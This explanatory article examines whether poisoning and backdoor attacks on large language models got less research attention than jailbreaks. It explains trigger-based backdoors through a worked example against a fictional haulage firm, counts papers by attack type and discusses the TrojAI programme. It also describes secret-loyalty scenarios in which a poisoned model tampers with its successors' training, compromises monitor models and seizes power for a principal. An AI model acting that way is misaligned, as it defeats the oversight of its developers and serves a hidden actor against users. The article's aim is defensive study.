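# Whether data poisoning and backdoors in large language models were neglected relative to jailbreaks

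## What are data poisoning and backdoors, and how do they differ from jailbreaks?

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or changes a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Often the goal is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that the model shows only when a particular trigger is present, such as a word, a phrase, a date or a situation. A jailbreak, by contrast, is a prompt that makes a finished model do what its developer trained it to refuse, without changing the model itself.

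After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, much of the security work on large language models (the text-predicting systems behind such chatbots) went into jailbreaks. Some researchers think that attacks on training data and on model weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour, got too little attention. Whether they are right depends partly on how different these attacks are from jailbreaks, which is easiest to see by following a model from the collection of its training data to its use by the public.

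### From web crawl to finished assistant

Developers start with text, most of it from the public web. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model of that name, describes this step in unusual numerical detail. The developers took 104 snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, containing 252.6 billion documents in total. They removed spam, adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages without English text, which left 38.8 billion documents. Removing duplicates reduced that to 9.7 billion. A classifier then scored each page for quality, and the developers drew a final mix of about 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), 76% of them from web pages.

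These filters remove junk, but they don't check whether a page is true or whether its author meant harm. This is the first place where poison can enter, because an attacker's original, well-written page should get through about as easily as anyone else's.

Pretraining comes next. It is the first and largest training stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token of all this text. The K2 Team (2026), in *K2-Horizon*, describes a current open model with 375 billion parameters (adjustable weights) that went through 15.1 trillion tokens of pretraining and then another 1.9 trillion of more carefully chosen text. The team's pretraining data included roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, which other models had written. That might sound like protection against a hostile web, but the team prompted some of those models with documents from its own web corpus, and it did not verify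 most of the output. (Whether poison survives such rewriting is a separate matter.)

Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant or agent. The K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train separate copies in five areas, including search and tool use. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a checker scores the outcome, and training strengthens whatever worked. The team then merged the copies and fine-tuned the result on demonstrations. Other developers also train on human judgements of which answer is better. Poison can enter at this stage too. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, describes attacks in which poisoned preference data plants a trigger that works on any request. Developers use less data in post-training and check it more closely, so outsiders have a harder time reaching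 it. But some of it comes from outside contractors, and an attacker might become one, as *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) points out.

The developer then evaluates the model and releases it, either as an online service or as weights that anyone can download. Downloadable weights give attackers another route, because someone can tamper with a copy and pass it on. Security researchers use the term "supply-chain attack" for any attack through something a developer gets from others, such as a dataset, a downloaded model or a contractor's labels.

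Jailbreaks and prompt injections are both prompt-level attacks, which happen once people are using the finished model and work entirely through its input. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, such as a web page, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, calls this the "indirect" form, to distinguish it from instructions that the user types in. The attack works because the developer's rules, the user's request and the web page all reach the model as one stream of text. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, compares the model to a "confusable deputy", an agent that an outsider can trick into misusing its authority.

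### Poison without a trigger, and backdoors from the inside

Poisoning does not have to produce a backdoor. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models under four attacks. Three used a trigger that, when included in the prompt, was meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat confidential text from its instructions, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger. Its poison documents consistently favoured one product over a rival, or one wrong answer to a factual comparison, to shift what the model told every user who asked. Medical misinformation is a more worrying example of poisoning without a trigger. NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which false medical claims in 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of harmful answers.

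A false belief planted in a model reaches more people than a backdoor does, but it is also easier to find. Anyone who asks the right question and knows the right answer can notice it, without guessing a secret trigger.

Poisoning attacks also differ in who controls the training. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) separates data poisoning, where the victim trains the model on tainted data using their own procedure, from model poisoning, where the attacker controls the training. An attacker who controls the training can rewrite its objective, choose the order of the data, test the result, and hand over a finished model. That attacker might be an employee, an intruder, the publisher of a doctored download, or the developer. A secret loyalty, meaning a deliberately planted and undisclosed disposition to advance a particular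 actor's interests, is most naturally a worry about people in this position.

The distinction matters for interpreting the evidence. In the 2024 "sleeper agents" experiment, the researchers ran the training themselves. Such an experiment can show how a backdoor behaves once it is in a model, but Zhang and colleagues question whether a real attacker would have such access.

### A worked example

Suppose a firm trains a coding assistant partly on web text, and an attacker wants to break into Marlowe Freight, a haulage company whose programmers use the assistant. The attacker gets 300 documents into a training corpus of one billion documents. The trained assistant writes normal code unless the name Marlowe Freight appears in the request or the surrounding files. In that case, it leaves out the check that stops one customer from reading another's records.

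If an attacker plants 300 documents in a training set of a billion, the poison count is 300 and the poison rate is 0.00003%. If the developer trains the next model on ten billion documents and the attacker adds nothing, the count stays at 300 while the rate falls to a tenth of what it was. Larger training sets therefore make poisoning harder if success depends on the rate, but not if it depends on the count. Souly and colleagues used 250 poisoned documents, about 420,000 tokens in all. These made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for their smallest model and 0.00016% for their largest, so a reader who saw only the percentages might think the two attacks were quite different.

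To measure the backdoor, a researcher who knows the trigger gives the assistant 200 requests that mention Marlowe Freight. If 170 of the answers lack the security check, the attack success rate is 85%. The researcher also needs a clean model for comparison, since ordinary assistants sometimes omit security checks too. The researcher then gives both models 1,000 requests that don't mention the company. If each makes about 40 mistakes, the poisoned assistant's behaviour on clean inputs is intact. Souly and colleagues add a third test with near-triggers, here requests that mention companies with similar names. A backdoor that also fires on those is imprecise, and someone is more likely to find it by accident.

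Attack success rates from different papers are often not comparable, because papers define a trial differently. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built something close to the Marlowe case. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data of small models, turned the models into agents that run commands on a computer, and used file paths containing a certain company's name as the trigger. The attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts for the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters, but they counted a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command. If attempts are independent, an attack that works one time in twenty would score about 81% by that measure. They argue, reasonably, that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success, but the 92.7% figure is not the chance that any single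 request goes wrong.

Now take the position of the developer, who has never heard of Marlowe Freight. Say the name turns up in one coding request per million. If $f$ is that frequency, $s$ the attack success rate and $n$ the number of test requests drawn at random, the chance of seeing the backdoor fire even once is

$$1-(1-fs)^n$$

With 10,000 tests this comes to a little under 1%. To reach 95%, the developer would need around 3.5 million tests, and would still have to recognise one insecure answer as sabotage among many thousands of ordinary mistakes. Marlowe's own programmers, however, might hit the trigger on their first morning.

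The experiments are consistent with this. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on a set of standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model. The poisoned models never produced the malicious command on an ordinary test of command-line tasks, and they produced it in at most 0.06% of samples on trigger-free versions of some of the attack prompts. According to the NIST glossary, a trigger must be rare in normal use for this kind of attack to work. But as the company-name trigger shows, testers may rarely use a word that the target uses routinely. All this assumes that the tester doesn't know the trigger. A tester who happened to try the right name would find the Marlowe backdoor almost at once.

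### Who attacks, who is harmed, and what anyone can do about it

| Attack | Who attacks | Who is harmed | Access needed | When someone can notice and repair it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Usually the user | The developer, and third parties if the output helps the user hurt them | The ability to send prompts | During use; the developer can block the prompt, close the account or retrain |
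| Prompt injection | A third party | Often the user | Control of a page, email or file that the model will read | During use; the hidden text is there to find, but the underlying weakness stays |
| Poisoning without a trigger | Anyone who can get text into the training data | Everyone who asks about the topic | Part of the training data | When someone checks answers on that topic; repair means more training |
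| Backdoor through poisoned data | The same | Whoever meets the trigger, or whoever its holder targets | Part of the training data, and sometimes a way to deliver the trigger | Possibly not until it fires, or later; repair means more training or starting again |
| Backdoor from someone who controls training | An insider, an intruder or the publisher of a doctored model | Users, and developers who build on the model | The training process or the weights | As above, except that the attacker may also run the tests |

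In a jailbreak, the user is usually the attacker, trying to get something the developer's rules forbid. The programmers at Marlowe Freight do nothing wrong and get bad code anyway, which is a large part of why backdoors seem more sinister. But prompt injection also turns a model against an innocent user, so this difference doesn't really separate training-time attacks from prompt-level ones. Vassilev and colleagues note that in many cases prompt injection harms the primary user. An argument that poisoning deserved more attention because it hurts innocent users would therefore apply to prompt injection as well.

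The attacks differ most in the last column. A developer can log a jailbreaker's attempts. According to Vassilev and colleagues, developers can also filter inputs and outputs, limit queries, ban offending accounts, and train models on known attacks. None of these is a complete fix, and they judge current models to be still highly vulnerable. Prompt injection may be harder to fix. The NCSC's author, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully eliminate the vulnerability. Still, a developer who spots a particular prompt-level attack can usually respond the same day.

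A developer who learns of a backdoor has fewer good options than one who learns of a jailbreak. Starting again from clean data requires finding the poison first, then repeating pretraining, the stage that uses the most computing power (over 90% of the total for Olmo 3). Further training on clean data takes much less computing power, but the backdoor may still work afterwards, a property called persistence. If the weights are already public, nobody can recall the copies.

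The delay also puts the attacker at a disadvantage. A jailbreaker can try a thousand prompts in an afternoon and keep the one that works, but an outside poisoner has to commit months ahead, without knowing the model's design, the rest of its data or its post-training, and may get only one chance. Hu and colleagues assumed an attacker with these limits. Their planted command still gave the attacker some flexibility, because it fetched a program from an address the attacker controlled, and the attacker could change that program at any time after the model's release.

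### Where the categories overlap

An attacker can build a backdoor that only switches off refusals. Souly and colleagues did this by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The resulting model refused harmful requests as usual but complied when a trigger followed the request. Vassilev and colleagues describe such a trigger as a universal jailbreak. The attacker installs the backdoor through poisoning, but using it resembles jailbreaking because the user is the attacker, knows the trigger and wants the forbidden answer. The user also doesn't have to search for a prompt that works, which is most of the labour in ordinary jailbreaking. Anyone counting papers on each kind of attack has to decide how to classify this one, and the choice will slightly change the totals.

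Backdoors can also overlap with prompt injection. Besides the company name, Hu and colleagues tested a trigger made of characters that almost never occur in normal text. No victim would type it by accident, so the attacker has to plant it somewhere the agent will read, as in a prompt injection. The planted text needs no instructions, because the model has already learned what to do when it sees the trigger. This trigger worked much less well than the company name, with a success rate of 10.5% in the largest model.

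## Who says poisoning was neglected, and what do they mean?

Researchers who say poisoning was neglected may mean that it got fewer papers and less money than jailbreaks. They may instead mean that it got less work than the risk warranted, which could be true even if both topics had the same number of papers, or that defenders wrongly believed the attack was infeasible. Each claim needs different evidence, and someone could accept one and reject the other two.

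### Complaints about jailbreak papers

Javier Rando, who has worked on several of the main poisoning experiments, is also a blunt critic of jailbreak research. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), a post for the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, Rando complains that jailbreaks have become "a new sort of ImageNet competition". (ImageNet is an image-recognition benchmark on which research teams competed for higher scores.) The typical paper Rando has in mind makes a small change to a known jailbreak and reports a success rate 5% higher. Many of these papers find another fictional scenario in which a model will play a harmful role. Rando doesn't think they teach much about why models fail. People who test defences still use the original version of GCG, an automated method that searches for text to add to a harmful request, and ignore its slightly better successors.

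Rando compares this with research on buffer overflows, bugs that let an attacker write past the end of a program's allotted memory. After the classic article on them, Rando says, academics did not write hundreds of papers on minor variants. The influential papers introduced new ways to exploit such bugs or new defences against them. Rando would still welcome a jailbreak paper that breaks a defence its makers call robust, finds a new type of weakness, or studies a new kind of system such as agents.

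None of this is a claim that poisoning was neglected. Near the end of *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, Rando tells researchers that it is "time to move on" and points them to an agenda listing hundreds of open problems. That agenda, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov, Rando and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to the claim. It has a section on poisoning, which says that research on language models' vulnerability to it "has been limited thus far". A reader can conclude from Rando's work that jailbreaks received too much attention and poisoning too little, but only by combining the two documents.

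It's also unclear that Rando expects poisoning research to go better than jailbreak research. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists seven difficulties in security research on language models, such as defining success and reproducing results. Poisoning research faces all seven, while jailbreak research faces six. A proper poisoning experiment requires training models from scratch, and a single training run for a leading model can cost millions of dollars. Researchers who switch from jailbreaks to poisoning may therefore make slower progress.

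The version of the post on ICLR Blogposts includes three replies that Rando collected from colleagues:

- Researchers are bad at judging the impact of their own work and tend to think that their paper is the one worth writing, so reviewers should share the job. Rando agrees, but thinks that posts like this one still help people reflect.
- Incremental work has value, because it brings people into the field and builds up knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely agrees, but would rather they did this on more promising problems where possible.
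- Models are in fact getting harder to break. Rando accepts this, but puts most of it down to companies wrapping their models in closed systems with many components. Every system can still be broken somehow, and the secrecy makes it harder to tell whether anyone understands the underlying problem better.

The case for incremental work seems strongest here, and poisoning research provides an example. Souly and colleagues used jailbroken models to produce the harmful answers for their backdoor that switches off refusals. They took the questions and grading instructions from StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark that Souly had helped create. Some work on jailbreaks was later useful for studying backdoors, so the two fields were not simply competing for researchers' time.

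The claim that poisoning got less attention than jailbreaks is the easiest of the three to check. Far more papers and funding for jailbreaks would support it. But if Rando is right that many jailbreak papers are near-copies of one another, a raw count exaggerates how much useful attention jailbreaks got.

### A large field with a gap in it

Many researchers were working on poisoning well before ChatGPT. The 2020 survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* refers to a "rapid surge in work on data poisoning and defenses against it". Four years later, Anwar and colleagues called the research limited. Both can be right, because the survey covers machine learning in general and Anwar and colleagues were writing about large language models. According to Fendley and colleagues, language model researchers borrowed much of their terminology from earlier work on poisoning image classifiers.

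Zhang and colleagues observed in October 2024 that work on poisoning language models had kept to post-training because pretraining a model is so expensive. A year later, Souly and colleagues discussed about eight earlier studies that poisoned some part of post-training and two that planted backdoors through pretraining. These counts give only a rough idea of the imbalance, but Souly and colleagues were publishing a pretraining study themselves and had good reason to look for earlier ones.

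Poisoning research produced a great many papers but left pretraining nearly untouched. That gap is important because pretraining is the stage that a stranger with a website can most easily reach, but "neglect" may not be a fair word for it. Anthropic, in its own account of the Souly study, says earlier experiments were small because of computing costs. A university group can test jailbreaks with little more than access to a model. If the same group can't afford to pretrain one, the lack of pretraining papers reflects what researchers could pay for and is weak evidence of what they thought was important.

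More recent papers identify narrower gaps. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, write that "few works have looked at" attacks on pretraining corpora. They object more specifically that earlier studies relied on a few well-known sources such as Wikipedia, which supplies only 0.067% of the documents in one modern corpus, and didn't check whether the poison would survive the developer's filters. By October 2026, Hu and colleagues could cite several pretraining studies, but they objected that all of them had tested what a chatbot writes rather than what an agent does.

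These statements deserve some skepticism because nearly everyone who says that poisoning is understudied works on poisoning, and researchers have to use a paper's introduction to justify the work. The gaps look real, and a count of studies by training stage could confirm them. But one can find a gap in any field by defining it narrowly enough, and the fact that few works have studied a topic doesn't imply that researchers were wrong to study others.

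### What defenders believed

The claim that defenders wrongly thought poisoning infeasible rests mainly on Souly and colleagues, who succeeded with 250 documents at every model size they tried. They point out that earlier pretraining studies assumed an attacker who controls a fixed percentage of the training data. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used rates of up to 0.1%. For the largest model in the Souly study, which trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the length used in that study. For K2-Horizon, with 15 trillion tokens, it would be about nine million. On those numbers, large models look nearly safe from outsiders, and Souly and colleagues warn defenders against being "caught unaware of attacks they thought were impossible".

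They do not name any defender who thought so. A percentage in an experiment is a design choice and may not reflect anyone's considered view of what an attacker needs. Zhang and colleagues trained all their models on the same number of tokens, so their results could not have shown whether the attack's success depended on the rate or the number of poisoned documents.

Some researchers warned early that the attack was realistic. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) argues that poisoning was becoming easier because developers increasingly trained on uncurated text from the web, and that one compromised model could spread its backdoors to the many systems built on it. Souly and colleagues themselves cite a 2023 paper by Carlini and colleagues with "practical" in its title. Others were sceptical. He, Xing and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM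 Development* that such attacks "face significant challenges in practice". This disagreement is among academics, but the beliefs that matter most here are those of the people who were running training pipelines.

Anthropic argues that 250 documents are trivial to write compared with millions, which puts the attack within reach of many more people. But it also argues that the finding is of limited use to attackers, because their main difficulty was always getting their text into the training set at all. (Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make the page longer.) If the second point is right, a developer who worried little about outside poisoners may have had a decent reason that was unrelated to the percentage of training data an attacker must poison.

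To show that defenders were mistaken, one would need threat models, security plans or data-screening practices from before October 2025 that dismissed pretraining poisoning because it seemed to need a large share of the data. If developers instead listed it as a live risk and spent their money elsewhere, they made a judgement about priorities, which might still have been a bad one. The defenders' belief would also have to be false. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they have not demonstrated an attack that survives realistic post-training, so their experiment did not refute a developer who doubted that outsiders' poisoning would still work in a finished assistant.

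### Secret loyalties and the argument from risk

The word "neglected" is most prominent in a paper about a narrower threat, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*. In this position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ask technical researchers to prioritise secret loyalties, in which a model covertly serves a "principal" such as a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. Regulators, customers and the press can object to an open loyalty, such as an instruction in a developer's published rules. A secret loyalty is built to escape that scrutiny, so they think defenders need technical ways to find it. They also think the problem is tractable, because a loyalty has a particular beneficiary, which gives defenders something specific to look for.

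Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a short notice about the paper, describes how Kwon and colleagues classify these loyalties by when they become active and what the model then does. Activation ranges from a single fixed trigger to the model's own continuous judgement of the situation, and the response ranges from one planned action to whatever the model thinks would help. The imaginary backdoor aimed at Marlowe Freight would be at the narrow end of both ranges. The proposed research is to build models with planted loyalties for study, test existing defences on them, find out which attack methods work, check whether models used as safety monitors can themselves carry backdoors, and learn to detect and remove a loyalty after training.

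As evidence, Kwon and colleagues cite loyalties that researchers have already trained into open-weight models. Black-box audits, in which the auditor sees only the model's answers, did not detect these loyalties. They also cite a deployed model, xAI's Grok 4, that consulted Elon Musk's views before answering some political questions. xAI called this behaviour unintended, and a secret loyalty has to be deliberate, so Grok is better treated as an illustration of what one might look like than as a known case.

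Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, works through how such a loyalty could end in catastrophe. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which it labels a rough note, considers attacks by a foreign power, a company insider, a misaligned AI system or some combination of these. It expects the attacks to become potentially catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research. In the scenario that needs no password, the sequence is roughly:

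1. An attacker poisons the training data so that a model always pursues a hidden goal, which includes passing the loyalty on.
2. The company hands over nearly all of its AI research to that model.
3. The model tampers with the training of its successors, until all of the company's most capable systems share the loyalty.
4. Those systems seize power for the principal.

In a variant, the loyalty stays dormant until an insider slips a password into the company's code or its models' instructions, and the models then pass the password to one another. The note also describes a password that only removes a model's safeguards. The insider would use the unrestricted model to plant a loyalty in the next one, and might use the same password to take over the models that monitor for such attacks. Forethought thinks this last attack is much less worrying than the others but possibly much harder to stop.

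Even if the danger lies with future systems, Forethought argues for working on it now, mainly because defences take time to develop. It proposes a contest in which a red team poisons a model and a blue team tries to detect it, with each side holding its methods fixed while the other improves. It also hopes to forecast when the attacks will become feasible and to learn which security measures companies need to start building early. In January 2026 it guessed that black-box audits could probably still catch a secret loyalty. If Kwon and colleagues are right, that guess was already too optimistic, at least for the simple loyalties that researchers have planted so far.

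The note divides additional research effort by how secure the companies turn out to be. About 40% would go to the case where they keep a tamper-proof record of all training data, audit the finished model and make sure that nobody can swap it for another. About 55% would go to the case where they do all this except track the data. The remaining 5% would go to the case where they only audit, and Forethought suspected that the leading companies were in this position. An attacker's easiest option there is probably to replace a deployed model with a doctored copy, which requires no data poisoning.

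This is a weak basis for saying that researchers should have worked on web poisoning instead of jailbreaks in 2023. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on defending against backdoors and secret loyalties, lists poisoned public datasets as the route for terrorists, hacking and recruited insiders or suppliers as the routes for states, and existing direct access as the route for insiders. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on the same threat, predicts that attackers will wait until AI systems can automate AI research and then use them to plant the loyalty. If so, the finding that 250 web documents can make a small model produce gibberish is only loosely related to the scenario that worries these authors most.

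The essay also gives reasons to think that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, where a model picks up bad goals that nobody intended. Defenders can list the people or groups a model might plausibly be loyal to (perhaps 25 high-priority ones, or up to 2,000 more if one counts every well-placed insider), and they can use models from different companies to check one another's work. This weakens one reason for calling the threat neglected and strengthens another, because a threat that ordinary precautions can stop is less worrying, but early research on it also achieves more for the same effort.

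*Why Formation Research is working on secret loyalties*, from a new organisation that builds test models of this kind, argues most plainly that the problem is important and tractable, and that "very few people are working on it right now". In the framework it uses, neglectedness depends only on how many people are working on a problem. Whether too few people are working on it depends on how likely someone is to carry out the attack, how bad the result would be, and how much another year of research would help.

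Those quantities are hard to estimate for any attack, but some evidence would change the estimates. Real incidents would support the view that poisoning got less work than the risk warranted. So would finding that developers now lack a defence that researchers could have developed with little effort in 2023. The view would be weaker if people able to poison a model keep finding it easier to steal data, bribe an employee or use prompt injection, or if the necessary defences could not have been developed on the weaker models of the time. The answer also depends on the date, because an attack that only becomes dangerous when AI systems do most AI research might have deserved very little attention in 2023 and a great deal in 2026.

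## How much research, money and official attention did each kind of attack get?

Researchers have written roughly two to four papers on prompt-level attacks for every paper on poisoning or backdoors in large models. The lower figure comes from a selective survey and the higher one from a much longer reading list. Papers on poisoning during pretraining are far rarer still. Yet before ChatGPT existed, American intelligence officials were already funding backdoor research, and the European Commission had written data poisoning into a draft law.

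### Poisoning research before ChatGPT

Accounts of data poisoning usually start with a 2012 paper by Biggio, Nelson and Laskov on support vector machines, which sort examples into two classes by drawing a boundary between them. They calculated where an attacker could add a point to the training data to do the most damage. In tests on handwritten digits, a single added point could raise the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The attack had no trigger and made the classifier worse for everyone.

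Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced backdoors in neural networks in 2017 with BadNets. They trained image classifiers that did well on ordinary test pictures but misread a stop sign with a small sticker on it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the backdoor could survive when someone adapted the network to a new task.

Another group soon planted a backdoor without the original training data, by reconstructing a substitute from the finished network. *Poison Frogs!* (2018) used poison images whose labels were all correct, so a person checking the dataset would see nothing wrong. A 2019 defence called Neural Cleanse looked for the smallest change that would make the network assign any picture to a given class, and treated an unusually small one as a likely trigger.

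Work on language followed. In 2020, Kurita, Michel and Neubig put backdoors into pretrained language models that other people would then fine-tune. In 2021, Wallace and colleagues showed that 50 poisoned examples could make a sentiment classifier (a model that labels text as positive or negative) tend to label a text positive whenever it mentioned a certain film character, even though none of the examples contained the character's name. That year, Schuster and colleagues also poisoned code-completion models so that they suggested insecure settings, and could target the files of a single developer or project. This closely resembles the imaginary attack on Marlowe Freight, and it came five years before Hu and colleagues tried something similar on agents.

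Researchers knew before the Souly study that training data was a target, but most of their methods were for classifiers. A classifier picks one label from a short list, so it is easy to define a successful attack and to search for a trigger one label at a time. Neither is easy for a chatbot, because it can write anything.

### Counting the papers

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety at Scale*, sort research on large models by type of attack and list the main methods in tables, which makes them easy to count. In the part on language models, they list:

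- 25 jailbreak attacks and 12 defences
- 11 prompt-injection attacks and 5 defences
- 10 adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an input so that the model gets it wrong, and 3 defences
- 20 backdoor and poisoning attacks and 14 defences

By this count, 34 papers covered backdoors and 37 covered jailbreaks. But jailbreaks are only one kind of prompt-level attack, and prompt-level attacks together had 66 papers, about twice the backdoor total. That total is the relevant comparison for the claim that training-time attacks were neglected in favour of prompt-level ones, while the similar counts for backdoors and jailbreaks are evidence against the narrower claim that they were neglected relative to jailbreaks.

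A larger sample is more lopsided. *Awesome LM SSP* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2024) lists papers on the safety, security and privacy of large models, sorted by topic. The list had 831 papers in mid-2024 and 2,352 by about January 2026 (CryptoAILab, *Awesome-LM-SSP*).

| | Ma and colleagues, language models only | Cong and colleagues, mid-2024 | CryptoAILab, about January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 37 | 167 | 530 |
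| Prompt injection | 16 | 14 | 114 |
| Adversarial examples | 13 | 65 | 105 |
| All prompt-level work | 66 | 246 | 749 |
| Poisoning and backdoors | 34 | 59 | 178 |
| Prompt-level papers for each poisoning or backdoor paper | 1.9 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

The reading list has three jailbreak papers for every paper on poisoning or backdoors, while the survey has about one. The most likely reason is that survey writers pick representative methods for each topic and leave out minor variants. If many jailbreak papers are near-copies, as Rando complains, a survey would leave out a larger share of jailbreak papers than of backdoor papers, which fits the counts. The list would then roughly measure how much researchers wrote, and the survey how many distinct ideas they had. But survey writers may instead prefer to give each topic a table of similar length, and we can't tell from the counts which explanation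 is right.

The ratio in the reading list barely changed in about a year and a half. Poisoning and backdoor papers tripled, and so did jailbreak papers, which weakens the case that jailbreaks were crowding out poisoning over this period. The ratio stayed stable partly because it includes papers on adversarial examples, many of which involve images and whose number grew slowly. Without them, the ratio rises from 3.1 to 3.6, because the number of prompt-injection papers grew eightfold. If poisoning fell behind any other kind of attack, it was prompt injection. The second snapshot was taken only about three months after the Souly study, too soon to show much of a response to it.

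These counts are all incomplete. Volunteers compile the reading list by hand and give special attention to models that handle images. By 2026 the list also had a separate heading for 132 papers on agents, some of which probably concern prompt injection or backdoors. Surveys also lag behind new research. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026; not the Zhang who led the pretraining study) sorted 1,162 papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security into attacks and defences, and both kinds seemed to become less common after 2022. Zhang attributes this to the time reviewers need to research, write and publish, not to a real slowdown in research. The same delay affects the count above. Ma and colleagues first posted their survey in February 2025 and revised it as late as April 2026, but none of the backdoor papers in their table is newer than 2024.

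Reclassifying the papers makes little difference to the comparison. Four of the 20 backdoor attacks are really prompt-level attacks, because they change only the input to a finished model. Three of them tamper with the worked examples in a prompt, and one tampers with documents that the model retrieves. Conversely, one of the 11 prompt-injection attacks poisons post-training data to make the model easier to inject, and Ma and colleagues list another poisoning attack under a separate heading for attacks that waste computing power. Moving all six papers gives 69 prompt-level papers to 32 on poisoning and backdoors, or 2.2 to 1.

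The choice of tests in the backdoor papers is a bigger problem for the count. Twelve of the 20 attacks and seven of the 14 defences used SST-2, a set of film-review sentences that a model has to label as positive or negative. Some of these papers also used harder tasks or newer models, but much of the backdoor column continues the classifier research of 2017 to 2021 on larger models. An attack that flips the label on a film review is fairly weak evidence about attacks that make a coding assistant omit a security check. Jailbreak papers are mostly about getting a chatbot to produce forbidden text, which is what attackers want from it.

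Backdoor research looks strongest on defence, at least in quantity. Ma and colleagues list more defences against backdoors than against jailbreaks, and only 1.4 backdoor attacks for each defence, compared with 2.1 for jailbreaks and 2.2 for prompt injection. Zhang found an average of 2.15 attack papers per defence paper across surveys of several areas of AI security. Zhang argues that the whole field rewards attacks too much, because an attack has to work only once to be worth publishing, while reviewers expect a defence to hold up against every attacker.

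Another count covers only poisoning. Fendley and colleagues searched the academic database Semantic Scholar for papers since 2018 whose title or abstract contained at least one term for each of poisoning, language models and training. After reading the results, they excluded jailbreaks, other attacks on finished models, and attacks on agents rather than the underlying model, which left 65 papers. The reading list is much longer, partly because it includes papers on defences and on models that handle images. Fendley and colleagues believed theirs was the first review devoted to poisoning language models, although other researchers had surveyed backdoors in such models the year before.

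Standard tests for backdoors arrived only months after those for jailbreaks. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, 2025) was meant to be the first comprehensive benchmark for backdoors in models that write text, and it covers eight types of attack, seven scenarios and seven defences. A preprint was out by August 2024. Jailbreak researchers had StrongREJECT and a few other benchmarks by that spring.

### How few of these papers concern pretraining

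The 20 backdoor attacks that Ma and colleagues list poison fine-tuning data, preference data or prompts, or edit the weights directly. None poisons a pretraining corpus. The list leaves out Zhang, Rando and colleagues' study of pretraining poisoning, which had come out the previous October, so it slightly understates the amount of research.

Reese and colleagues describe six attacks on language models in their review, including the one from that pretraining study. Three of the six also appear in Ma and colleagues' table. Together the two sources list 23 different attacks, and one of these (about 4%) targets pretraining. If the same share held for the 178 poisoning and backdoor papers in the reading list, about eight would concern pretraining, compared with 530 papers on jailbreaks.

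This estimate is very rough because it rests on a single paper. About one in five of the earlier studies that Souly and colleagues discussed were on poisoning pretraining, and that share of the 178 papers would be around 35. That is probably too high, because they were looking for pretraining studies and because the 178 include defences and work on images. Even 35 would mean 15 jailbreak papers for each paper on poisoning pretraining. The claim of neglect is much stronger for this narrow topic than for poisoning and backdoors as a whole, although the cost of pretraining explains some of the gap.

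### TrojAI

The largest official effort described here, TrojAI, began well before the jailbreak boom. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, announced the programme in February 2019 to find "trojans", another word for backdoors. Its partner, the Army Research Office, envisioned a two-year project with several funded teams. Work started in 2020, but IARPA extended the programme in 2022, and the teams were still being tested in late 2024.

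The programme's managers chose to inspect finished models. According to GCN's *Identifying Trojans in AI* (2019), they thought it impossible to clean and secure the whole supply of training data. They also had in mind organisations that get models from someone else and never see the training data. This was sensible for an intelligence agency that buys or downloads models. But it meant that the programme's initial scope excluded finding poisoned documents in a corpus, which is the defence that developers worried about poisoned web pages need. The teams did only a little work on it.

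TrojAI ran as a series of contests. Testers at NIST and other laboratories trained models, some clean and some with backdoors, and kept the test models secret. Each of the four research teams submitted software that examined a model and estimated how likely it was to contain a backdoor. A public leaderboard showed the scores. Outside groups could also enter, but they participated less than IARPA had hoped.

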